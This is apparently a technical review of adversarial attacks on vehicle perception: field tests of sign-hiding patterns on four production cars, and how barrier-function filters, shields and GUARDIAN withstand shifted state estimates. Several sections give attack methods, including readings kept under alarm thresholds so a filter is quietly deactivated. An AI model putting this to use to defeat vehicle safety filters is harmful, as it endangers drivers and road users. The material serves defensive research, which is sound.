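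The tests took place on a sunny rooftop car park at 5 mph. Each car started from beyond the distance at which it detected a clean sign, about 50 metres, and drove past the sign three times for each pattern. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The cars that read speed limits display a new limit only from that point. The tests did not measure braking or any other movement.

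| Car and sign | Stores a detected sign for 60 s | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Both successful patterns hid C2's stop sign in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. One was the pattern by Eykholt and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN, although the original work reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE failed on every car, though its original paper reported a transfer rate of 89.8% and success against one unnamed commercial model. A high transfer rate between research detectors is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will work on a particular car.

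Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues argue that, because the results were identical, a few more runs would probably not have changed the outcome, but runs past the same sign in the same light can easily give the same result. Testing one model already took over two hours, and 30 runs per sign would have continued long after the light had changed.

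They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share would fall to about 19%, even if all of a brand's models used the same system.

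### How a memory of past signs changes the attack

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a real sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove three of the cars past the sign's former location, the systems behaved as if the sign were still there. These systems store a sign's type and location until the car has passed it, a design the researchers call spatial memorisation, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a lost detection for at most about three seconds.

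This makes it harder to hide a sign, because one successful detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes a false sign easier, because the attacker needs only one false detection. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the system to detect and store a sign. If $h_j$ is the chance that the attack hides a real sign throughout stretch $j$, and $a_j$ the chance that it triggers a false sign there, then

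$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j).$$

The number of stretches is $m=d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the detection distance, $v$ the speed and $t$ the time the system needs to store a sign. For example, a car travelling at 30 mph that detects signs from 40 metres away and needs 0.6 seconds to store one passes through about five stretches. If each kind of attack works half the time in each stretch, the hiding attack succeeds on 3% of approaches and the false-sign attack on 97%.

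Wang and colleagues tested the three hiding attacks outdoors on research detectors and put the results into this formula, averaging over several speeds and storage times. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the estimated rate for a whole approach. The transferred rates are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, approach | Transferred, per frame | Transferred, approach |
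|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly at just one range of distances. The white-box pattern by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. SIB also includes a false-sign attack, which in the white-box test succeeded in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack. Over a whole approach, however, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding.

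These are estimates for research detectors, and Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, which can understate how well a hiding attack works, as it could in the 2023 simulations.

The memory also doesn't explain the results on the cars very well. All six patterns failed on C1, which had no such memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled was C2, which had one. Poor transfer to unfamiliar networks could account for most of the failures by itself. The low test speed may also have made the patterns more likely to fail. At 5 mph, the approach in the example above has about 30 stretches instead of five, so a pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time in each would succeed on 4% of approaches, compared with 59% at 30 mph. The failures in the car park are therefore weaker evidence that the same patterns would fail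 at road speed.

A car with this memory might be especially vulnerable to phantoms, since a billboard could show a false sign for a second and the system might remember it until the car had passed. This is only an inference, because the memory tests used real signs. For an altered speed limit like McAfee's, the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the attack has to work close to the sign, where the digits look largest; otherwise, it only has to work on the first reading.

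Because the software is secret, nobody outside the companies can say why C2 missed its stop sign or whether an update has since fixed the error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or may still use an older network, but they could test neither idea. They informed all four manufacturers but quote no replies. The anonymity agreement also prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the car that failed.

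### The record on public roads

Tape and stickers are cheap, so someone could already have used them maliciously. In 2019 Tesla told Keen Lab that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. McAfee described its work as "highly academic at this time". The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS* noted that nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* attributed the absence of earlier attacks to their complexity, but this explanation is less convincing when a strip of tape or a projector is enough to carry one out.

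None of this rules out a past attack. Tesla did not say how it had looked for affected customers, and it had an interest in finding none. An investigator would have to link a sudden swerve or stop to something that may be gone, since a phantom leaves nothing on the road and an attacker can peel off a sticker. If the driver takes over in time, there may be no crash to investigate. Even a recording of a car swerving towards a mark on the road would not prove an attack, because tar marks and shadows can also disrupt lane centring.

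## Theory: how a perception error passes through a barrier function or shield

The tests on production cars do not show whether a safety filter would have stopped a wrong command. We can partly answer that question from theory. Because a filter's guarantee is a theorem, we can work out which of its premises an attack breaks and how large an error the filter can withstand.

A perception error breaks a barrier function's premise that the filter receives the true state. Designers can build in an allowance for errors up to a stated bound, but in a simple model of a car in its lane, the allowance stops working once the possible error exceeds the room on each side of the car. Shields have a similar limit in discrete form, and neither kind of filter can allow for an obstacle that is missing from its input.

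### The barrier condition

Let $h(x)$ be the barrier function, so that the safe set contains every state $x$ with $h(x)\ge 0$. The filter accepts an input $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. If $\alpha(h)=h$, which is a decay rate of 1 per second, the condition implies $h(t)\ge h(0)\exp(-t)$, which never becomes negative.

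The usual vehicle models have the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, which splits the rate of change of $h$ into two parts, $L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u$. The first is the rate at which $h$ would change with no input, and $L_gh$ measures how strongly the input changes it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the filter as the optimisation

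$$k(x)=\arg\min_u \tfrac12\|u-k_d(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u\ge-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $k_d(x)$ is the controller's proposed input. The filter passes a proposal that already meets the condition and otherwise makes the smallest change that meets it.

For example, suppose a centred car has 0.9 metres of room on each side. Let $e$ be its offset from the lane centre, positive to the right, and suppose that steering sets the sideways speed directly, so $\dot e=u$. Each lane line has its own barrier function, $h_R=0.9-e$ on the right and $h_L=0.9+e$ on the left. With a decay rate of 1 per second, the two conditions together are

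$$-(0.9+e)\ \le\ u\ \le\ 0.9-e .$$

A centred car may move sideways at up to 0.9 metres a second in either direction. When it is 0.6 metres to the right of centre, it may move further right at no more than 0.3 metres a second.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong

A real filter has only the estimate $\hat x$, so it enforces the condition at $\hat x$. The safety proof requires the condition to hold at the true state $x$, because $x$ must stay in the safe set. When $\hat x$ and $x$ differ, satisfying the condition at $\hat x$ does not imply that it holds at $x$.

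Suppose an attack shifts the estimated offset 1.2 metres to the left, so that $\hat e=e-1.2$. To centre the car, the controller requests a sideways speed of 1 metre a second for each metre of estimated offset. The table describes a car that starts in the true centre of its lane, with speeds in metres a second and positive to the right.

| Time | True offset | Estimated offset | Requested speed | Filter's upper limit | Correct upper limit |
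|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | −1.20 m | 1.20 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 s | 0.47 m | −0.73 m | 0.73 | 1.63 | 0.43 |
| 1.39 s | 0.90 m | −0.30 m | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Settled | 1.20 m | 0 m | 0 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

The car reaches the line after 1.39 seconds and settles 0.3 metres beyond it. The filter then computes the full 0.9 metres of room on each side. It never changes a command, although the controller's request is above the correct limit from the start. The controller and the filter fail together because they share one estimate. With its own accurate estimate, the filter would hold the car to the correct limit, and the car would approach the line without crossing it.

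The misled filter protects a lane of the right width in the wrong place, from 0.3 to 2.1 metres to the right of the true centre. This can be worse than having no filter. At the start, the car appears to be 0.3 metres over the left line, so the filter requires it to move right at at least 0.3 metres a second, even if the driver wants to go straight. In this example, that requirement alone would take the car only 0.3 metres from the centre. But if the shift were more than 1.8 metres, the protected lane would not overlap the real one, and the filter alone would push the car over the line.

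### An allowance for bounded errors

Dean and colleagues repair the guarantee by assuming a bound $E$ on the error, $\|\hat x-x\|\le E$. To derive their condition, collect everything that has to be non-negative into one function:

$$c(x,u)=L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u+\alpha(h(x)).$$

The filter can compute $c(\hat x,u)$ but needs $c(x,u)\ge0$. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit change in the state. If $K_f$, $K_g$ and $K_\alpha$ are the Lipschitz constants of $L_fh$, $L_gh$ and $\alpha(h)$, then moving from the estimate to the true state can reduce $c$ by at most

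$$E\,(K_f+K_\alpha+K_g\|u\|).$$

It is therefore enough to subtract this amount in advance:

$$L_fh(\hat x)+L_gh(\hat x)\,u-E\,(K_f+K_\alpha+K_g\|u\|)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

This is the measurement-robust barrier condition. If it holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition holds at every state within $E$ of the estimate, including the true state.

The term with $\|u\|$ matters when the effect of an input depends on the state. Suppose one unit of steering appears to raise $h$ by 1 per second, but an error in the estimated heading could make the true rate up to 0.3 lower. The filter must then use 0.7. If the uncertainty is larger than the apparent effect, steering might reduce $h$, and the condition can hold only where the car would stay safe without any steering.

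In the lane model, steering has the same effect everywhere and the car does not drift, so $K_f=K_g=0$. The barrier functions change by 1 metre for each metre of offset, so $K_\alpha=1$. The permitted range becomes

$$-(0.9+\hat e)+E\ \le\ u\ \le\ 0.9-\hat e-E .$$

An input that satisfies both sides exists only if $E\le 0.9$ metres. This limit does not depend on the estimated offset or the decay rate.

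With $E=0.4$, the filter withstands a 0.4-metre shift like the one that misled it in the first highway example. But it also limits a car that appears centred to a sideways speed of 0.5 metres a second instead of 0.9, and keeps the estimated position at least 0.4 metres from each line even when there is no attack.

No allowance of this kind can cover the 1.2-metre attack. When the car appears centred, a filter designed for $E=1.2$ would have to move it left at 0.3 metres a second or more, in case it is really over the right line, and also right at the same speed, in case it is over the left one. For cases with no solution, Dean and colleagues describe a relaxed filter that always returns an answer because it may violate the condition, subject to a large penalty. If the penalty applies equally to both lines, it is smallest at $u=-\hat e$. This is the same as the centring controller's command,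 so the car again settles 0.3 metres over the line, as the attacker wants.

The 0.9-metre limit applies to this condition and does not prove that no safe action exists. In the lane model, a car that starts inside its lane and never moves sideways stays there, however bad the estimate. The condition rules out never moving sideways because it also covers the case where the car has already left the lane and must return. On a real road, bends and crosswinds move the car sideways, and a car that can't tell one edge of the lane from the other can't correct for them.

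The limit comes from having two lines. For a single barrier function, Dean and colleagues show that a suitable input exists if

$$E<\max\left\{\frac{\|L_gh(\hat x)\|}{K_g},\ \frac{L_fh(\hat x)+\alpha(h(\hat x))}{K_f+K_\alpha}\right\}.$$

The first term is the error at which the direction of steering's effect becomes uncertain, and the second is the largest error at which the car is safe without steering. With only one lane line, $K_g=0$, so the first term is unbounded, and the car can always steer away from the line.

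### How far the tests support the allowance

Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits. They subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust filter.

In a second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera. The robust filter, with the assumed error bound $E$ set to 0.2, again kept the Segway safe, while the ordinary filter did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above $E$, so the theorem did not cover the whole run. The team also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points. This method can miss steeper slopes between those points, so the allowance may have been slightly too small.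 Both problems are minor in a demonstration but would matter in a safety certificate.

A more serious limitation is that the bound $E$ may not hold under attack. Dean and colleagues relate $E$ to how densely the training data cover the states near the current one, assuming that the image depends only on the state and that the state can in principle be recovered from the image. A fixed patch on the road may leave both assumptions true and still invalidate the bound, because the camera now produces different images from those used in training. A bound for attacks has to come from analyzing the network under the specified changes to the image.

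Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, do not assume that each image identifies one state. They treat the perception system as a black box whose errors may be strongly biased in some states, and use a statistical model to turn each perceived state into a set that contains the true state with high probability. They then train a controller and a barrier function together to keep the system safe for the states in that set. If different states look too similar for this to work, the method lists the perceived states that prevent it, which could help a designer find weak points. However, the statistical model learns from samples of the perception system's behavior, which an attack changes, so the high probability is established only for the conditions under which the designers took the samples.

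### Robust barrier functions and the enlarged safe set

The measurement-robust filter needs $E$ before it can run. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a robust barrier condition that does not:

$$L_fh(\hat x)+L_gh(\hat x)\,u+\alpha(h(\hat x))\ \ge\ \gamma_1\|L_gh(\hat x)\|+\gamma_2\|L_gh(\hat x)\|^2 .$$

The designer chooses the positive numbers $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The proof models an error in the estimate as an error in the command. If the filtered command changes by at most $K_k$ per unit change in the estimate, an estimation error of size $E$ changes the command by at most $d=K_kE$. This reduces the rate of change of $h$ by at most $d\,\|L_gh\|$.

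If $d\le\gamma_1$, the first term on the right covers the whole loss and the original set stays safe. If $d$ is larger, completing the square gives the worst shortfall:

$$\min_{y\ge0}\big(\gamma_1y+\gamma_2y^2-d\,y\big)=-\frac{(d-\gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}.$$

With $\alpha(h)=h$, the filter then protects only the enlarged set

$$h(x)\ \ge\ -\frac{(d-\gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}.$$

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) had found a similar relaxed set for disturbances to a vehicle's motion.

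In the lane example, take $\gamma_1=0.4$ and $\gamma_2=0.2$, and suppose the filtered command changes by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of estimated offset, so that $d=E$.

| Largest error | What the theorem protects |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 m | The lane itself |
| 0.8 m | The lane plus 0.2 m on each side |
| 1.2 m | The lane plus 0.8 m on each side |

Whether an enlarged set is acceptable depends on what lies beside the lane. An extra 0.2 metres may be harmless next to an empty hard shoulder but not next to a concrete barrier. A designer could start with a narrower lane, so that the enlarged one fits inside the real one, but the same limit on $E$ applies. Suppose the narrower lane leaves $w$ metres on each side. In this model the two robust terms act as one margin $m=\gamma_1+\gamma_2$, and an input can satisfy the constraints for both lane edges only if $m\le w$. When $E$ exceeds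 $m$, the car can reach up to $w+E-m$ from the centre. Because $m\le w$, this distance is at least $E$, so the car is certain to stay within 0.9 metres only if $E\le0.9$.

Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that if the inputs have no limits, a robust barrier function exists whenever an ordinary one does. They present this as an advantage over the measurement-robust version, which may not exist. The advantage is real, but it doesn't mean the filter can withstand every error. For example, the two lane lines can be combined into the single barrier function $h=0.81-e^2$, for which the robust condition always has a solution. But when the car appears to be left of centre, this condition only sets a minimum rightward speed. Under the 1.2-metre attack, the filter would either allow the controller's request or require a faster move to the right, and the car would still cross the line.

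The method calculates the command without $E$, but the designer still needs $E$ to know which set the filter protects.

The robust condition has a clearer advantage when the vehicle has already left the safe set. It draws the vehicle back towards the original or enlarged set, whereas the measurement-robust theorem covers only vehicles that are still inside. In one simulation by Nanayakkara and colleagues, the safe set ran from −1 to 1 and the system started at 1.3. With a large enough constant error, the measurement-robust controller let the state grow without bound, while the robust controller kept it bounded.

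They also tested errors that always make the vehicle appear deeper inside the safe set than it is, as an attacker would want. In a simulated corridor, the ordinary filter failed at an error setting of 0.1, while robust filters with both terms kept the robot inside up to higher error settings. Larger values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ had drawbacks. With both set to 2 and the error at 0.1, the robot stayed close to the middle of the corridor instead of following its intended path. Very large values can also reduce the error that the filter tolerates, because they make the command more sensitive to the estimate and so increase $K_k$.

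### Adjusting the margin while driving

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces the enlargement of the safe set by choosing $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ again at every control step. The software samples states within the current error bound, calculates how much the command would vary between them, and selects the values that enlarge the set least. On the robot, this took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available for each step.

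The method was tested on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised platform. With both robust terms set to zero, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With fixed terms, it stayed safe but strayed further from its intended path. A version that relaxed the terms according to the estimated margin, without using the current error bound, had worked in simulation, but on the robot it violated the safety limit. The version that adjusted the terms to the current error bound stayed safe and followed the path most closely.

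This is good evidence that ordinary estimation errors can defeat an unprotected filter on real hardware. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the error bound came from the positioning software's own measure of uncertainty, at 95% confidence. An attack might move the estimate without raising that measure, which would leave the filter's margin too small. The samples may also miss the worst state within the bound.

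Rober, Rose and How (2026) point out in *GUARDIAN* that attacks typically cause larger errors than random noise or imperfect learning. Errors from attacks are therefore more likely to exceed the thresholds of both the measurement-robust and the robust filters.

### Shields and wrong labels

To build a shield, designers start with all the discrete states that obey the safety rule. They remove any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeat this until there are no such states left. The shield then permits an action only if every possible next state is in the final set.

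For example, a robot approaches a fixed obstacle, and the model records the distance between them in cells. The robot can stop or advance. Advancing usually moves it one cell but has a 10% chance of moving it two. The rule is that the distance must never reach zero.

| True distance | Possible distance after advancing | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 2 or 1 | Allow |
| 2 cells | 1 or 0 | Block |
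| 1 cell | 0 | Block |

If the true distance is two cells but the network labels it three, the shield looks up the wrong row and allows the robot to advance. The shield has worked as designed, with a correct model and rule, but the robot now has a 10% chance of hitting the obstacle.

A barrier filter's limit shifts in proportion to the error in the estimate, but a shield's decision changes only when the error moves the estimate across a boundary between labels. For example, suppose each cell is 10 metres long and the shield blocks the action until the third cell, which begins at 20 metres. At a true distance of 19.5 metres, overestimating by 1 metre unblocks the action, while at 12 metres, overestimating by 7 metres changes nothing. An attacker therefore gains most near a boundary, and the average error in metres is a poor guide to the risk.

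### Belief-based and probabilistic shields

A belief-based shield keeps a set of all the states the robot could be in, instead of trusting the latest label. Let $B_t$ be that set at time $t$, $a_t$ the action taken and $o_{t+1}$ the next label. If $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that can follow $s$ after action $a$, and $O(s')$ the set of labels the network might output in state $s'$, the update is

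$$B_{t+1}=\{s' : s'\in\mathrm{Post}(s,a_t)\ \text{for some}\ s\in B_t,\ \text{and}\ o_{t+1}\in O(s')\}.$$

The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

Suppose the designers allow for labels that are wrong by one cell. A first label of three then means that the distance could be two, three or four cells, so the shield blocks the advance. Keeping track of earlier distances also helps. If the distance is known to be two cells and the robot stops, a later label of three cannot change the set of possible distances, because neither the robot nor the obstacle is moving. A single wrong label after a reliable one therefore does no harm.

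The repair has the same kind of limit as the bound $E$. If the attack makes a distance of two cells look like four, the shield considers only three, four and five, and lets the robot advance. The designers could allow for any label in any state, but then the camera would provide no information and the robot could move only as far as its earlier knowledge permitted.

The same action also has to be safe in every possible state. A moving robot that has to swerve, but doesn't know whether the obstacle is on its left or its right, has a safe action in each case but no action that is safe in both. This is the discrete version of the conflict between the two lane lines. To avoid such situations, the designers have to analyse sets of states instead of single states, and with $n$ states there can be up to $2^n$ sets to analyse.

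A belief-based shield can also block almost everything, because it treats a remote possibility like a likely one. A probabilistic shield instead blocks an action only if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. This helps with wrong labels only if the risk estimate includes how often the network is wrong.

Suppose distances of two and three cells are equally likely beforehand. In ordinary tests, the network outputs "three" in 2% of cases when the true distance is two, and in 95% when it is three. After one label of "three", the probability that the true distance is two is

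$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.95}\approx 2.1\%,$$

and the risk of a collision on the next advance is about 0.2%. A shield with a threshold of 1% allows it. If a patch makes the network output "three" in 90% of cases when the distance is two, the same calculation gives a risk of 4.9%, and the shield should have blocked the action.

Combining several frames can make the mistake worse. If the shield treats frames as independent, three consecutive labels of "three" reduce its estimated probability that the true distance is two to about one in 100,000. A printed patch can easily cause the same error in all three frames, so the extra frames lower this estimate while adding little information. To guard against such patches, the shield needs error rates that remain valid under attack and a model of how errors persist from frame to frame.

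### When the obstacle is missing

A bound on distance error is useful only if the network outputs a distance. Suppose a car's speed $v$ can be set directly, and the car must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle at distance $D$. With $h=D-5$ and a decay rate of 1 per second, the filter permits $v\le D-5$. At a true distance of 15 metres, the limit is 10 metres per second. If an attack raises the estimated distance to 19 metres, the limit rises to 14 metres per second. Subtracting an error allowance of $E=4$ metres from the estimate brings the limit back to 10.

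If the detector misses the obstacle, the filter has no $D$ and no condition to enforce. With several obstacles, the filter permits only inputs that satisfy the condition for every detected obstacle, so missing one can only enlarge the set of permitted inputs. No value of $E$ corrects a missed detection, because there is no estimate to subtract it from. A shield has the same problem if its model places the car in a "no obstacle" state, where the shield blocks nothing.

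The tests of robust barrier functions do not cover this failure. For their robot trial, Daş and colleagues measured the obstacles' positions and calculated the safety function in advance, so perception errors affected only the robot's estimate of its own position. The Segway and corridor simulations also used fixed safe sets.

One remedy is for the filter to treat space as occupied until the sensors show that it is free. A missed obstacle then does no harm unless the network also wrongly labels its space as clear. An attacker may be able to cause this second error too, but has to do so separately. However, the car must then slow down for every area it can't see, such as the road behind a parked van. Another remedy is to keep an obstacle in memory after the network stops reporting it, much as some production cars store traffic signs. This works only if the network detected the obstacle at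 least once before the attack took effect.

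## Experiments on safety filters under attack

Simulations confirm the theoretical prediction that an attacker who shifts the state estimate can make a vehicle unsafe even when its filter works as designed. They also show that a filter can still protect the vehicle if it accounts for every state the received image could represent. GUARDIAN, a filter that Rober and colleagues built on this idea, kept a simulated aircraft on its runway while an attack altered the camera images, whereas an attacked aircraft without the filter left the runway. However, GUARDIAN's guarantee covers only small pixel changes, and it no longer holds when the estimate is so uncertain that the vehicle could be at either edge of the safe area.

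### False readings that deactivate a filter

Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, call a barrier filter deactivated when it would accept at least one action that looks safe from the estimated state but is unsafe in the true one. Their attacker can replace readings on the way from the sensors to the software that estimates the state. That software predicts each reading, corrects its estimate according to the difference, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold $\delta$. If $\hat y$ is the predicted reading, $h$ the barrier function and $K$ the strength of the correction, the attacker sends

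$$y^a=\arg\max_y\ \nabla h(\hat x)^{\top}K\,y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|y-\hat y\|\le\delta .$$

This is the reading that does most to make the vehicle look safe without setting off the alarm.

Small differences can add up to a large error. Suppose the software in the lane model corrects its estimate by 2 metres a second for each metre of difference, and the alarm threshold is 0.1 metres. If every false reading is 0.1 metres to the left of the predicted one, the estimate drifts from the true position by 0.2 metres a second. After six seconds the gap is 1.2 metres, the error that put the car over the line in the earlier example.

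Under the attack, the differences all point towards greater safety, while ordinary noise points both ways, so Arnström and Teixeira propose a second alarm that averages the direction of the differences over time. An attacker who knows about this alarm could presumably mix in some readings that point the other way, but the estimate would then drift more slowly.

This attacker needs to know a lot, including the estimator's settings and the current safety margin. The later *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) removes most of these requirements. The attacker records the readings, the predicted readings and the control commands for 100 seconds, fits a model to them, and uses the region the system visited as a guess at its safe set.

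In one simulation, a filter had to keep a pendulum within 0.25 radians (about 14°) of upright. Under attack, the true state left the safe set while the estimated state stayed inside it. The differences were no larger than ordinary noise, although they had a clear bias. The controller was an ordinary one trying to balance the pendulum, so the attacker didn't also have to supply a dangerous command.

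Only part of this applies to cameras. This attacker chooses every reading freely, while a road patch has one fixed pattern and acts through the vision network. But a patch that gradually shifts the estimated lane offset could avoid triggering an alarm that detects only sudden jumps.

### Attacks that improve performance

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, show why a robot under attack can still do its job well enough that an operator may not notice the attack. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate total, which measures its safety violations, below a limit. Safety depends on the learned policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, because there is no separate filter.

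Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the limit. Every tempting policy must exceed the limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best one within it. An attacker who makes an optimal agent earn even more reward has therefore also made it unsafe. For a true state $s$, the attacker looks for the altered observation

$$\nu(s)=\arg\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,\tilde a)\big],$$

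where $\pi$ is the policy, $\tilde a$ the action it chooses from the altered observation, and $Q_r$ the total future reward expected from that action.

The tests used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the "Run" tasks, these agents earned reward for speed but incurred a cost for exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the "Circle" tasks, they earned reward for following a circle that extended beyond the permitted area. The table shows the effect of the reward-seeking attack and the cost under attack after adversarial training against it.

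| Task | Reward: clean → attacked | Cost: clean → attacked | Attacked cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184.1 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 78.8 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 120.7 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89.2 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 80.6 | 3.0 |

The claim that the attack is stealthy holds for four of the six tasks, where the reward rose and an operator who monitored only performance would have seen nothing wrong. In the other two, the reward fell by a third and by 83%, which would be easy to notice. An older attack, which makes the agent's action as different as possible from its normal one, lowered the reward but did little to increase the cost. This can happen when a large disruption keeps a robot away from the places where it would do harm.

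Adversarial training made the agents much safer but reduced their reward without an attack by 11% to 49%. It used the same perturbation budget as the test, so the results don't show how the agents would perform under a stronger attack. All the perturbations changed lists of numbers describing the robot's state, not images.

### How GUARDIAN chooses an action

GUARDIAN treats every frame as possibly attacked and does not try to detect attacks. It computes where the vehicle could be and checks each command against the worst of those positions.

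To judge a possibility, it uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that treats safety as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind. Let $c(x)$ be the present safety margin, such as the distance to the runway edge, which is negative outside the safe area. Let $f(x,u,d)$ be the next state after control $u$ and disturbance $d$. The method starts from $V_T(x)=c(x)$ at a final time $T$ and works backwards:

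$$V_k(x)=\min\Big(c(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big).$$

At each step, the backward calculation takes the smaller of the present margin and the best margin that the controller can secure at the next step. Over a long enough horizon, $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the vehicle will have under the best control and the worst disturbances. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second, 10 metres from a wall, has a positive margin now. But if it can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 33 metres to stop, so $V$ is about −23 metres. The calculation finds this braking distance automatically, whereas someone designing a barrier function by hand has to build it in.

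An ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter passes a command if $V$ will still be non-negative after the next step, whatever the disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest action. Like an ordinary barrier filter, it relies on a single estimated state. GUARDIAN instead constructs a set of possible states in three steps:

1. The attacker may have changed each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, so the unaltered image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the one received.
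2. A verification tool calculates a lower limit $\underline{x}_t$ and an upper limit $\overline{x}_t$ on the network's output over all images in that range.
3. The software widens these limits by $e$, the largest error the network makes on unaltered images.

The true state then lies in the set

$$\bar X_t=[\,\underline{x}_t-e,\ \overline{x}_t+e\,],$$

and the filter scores a command by its worst outcome over that set:

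$$\Phi(\bar X_t,u)=\min_{s\in\bar X_t,\ d}V\big(f(s,u,d)\big).$$

The filter passes the controller's command if its score is non-negative and otherwise applies the command with the highest score. Dean and colleagues assumed an error bound $E$, but here the software calculates the part of the error due to the attack for each image. The other part, $e$, still comes from calibration after training, so it could be too small in conditions the calibration did not cover.

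### The taxiing aircraft

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A network estimated the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple controller steered it towards the centreline, which was 10 metres from each runway edge. The attack used projected gradient descent with a pixel budget of 0.021.

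The aircraft left the runway when it had no filter and stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the set of possible states extended beyond its edge, and the filter commanded the maximum right turn of 12°. Each step took 0.032 seconds to calculate, about a third of the 0.1 seconds available.

The turn was safe even though the filter could not rule out that the aircraft had already left the runway. All the possible states near or beyond the edge were on the same side, so turning right helped in every one of them. The true state was still safe, so some permitted steering angle would have kept the aircraft safe, and turning as far right as possible was at least as good as that angle. The same reasoning is the main step in the proof of GUARDIAN's guarantee.

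To check the guarantee, the researchers generated 100,000 sample trajectories, and all of them stayed on the runway. The samples started from different states within the first calculated set and met different random disturbances, but they all reused the sets and commands from one attacked run. The software also moved any sample that left the current set back into it. The test shows that the commands in that run would have been safe wherever in the set the aircraft really was, but it does not cover other attacks.

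### Landmarks and a comparison with barrier filters

A second simulation replaced the camera with measured distances to four landmarks. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons used the last three sets of measurements to estimate the position and velocity of a vehicle that had to stay within a 10-by-10-metre area. The attack shifted the estimate towards the centre, so the vehicle drifted outwards. The researchers ran 20 trajectories for each filter and each of two landmark layouts. GUARDIAN kept all the trajectories inside the area, but an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter did not.

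The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, because the distances to them gave little information about movement across that diagonal. GUARDIAN's sets grew in the same places, and the filter kept the vehicle further from the edge there. A filter with one fixed error bound would have to keep the vehicle that far from the edge everywhere.

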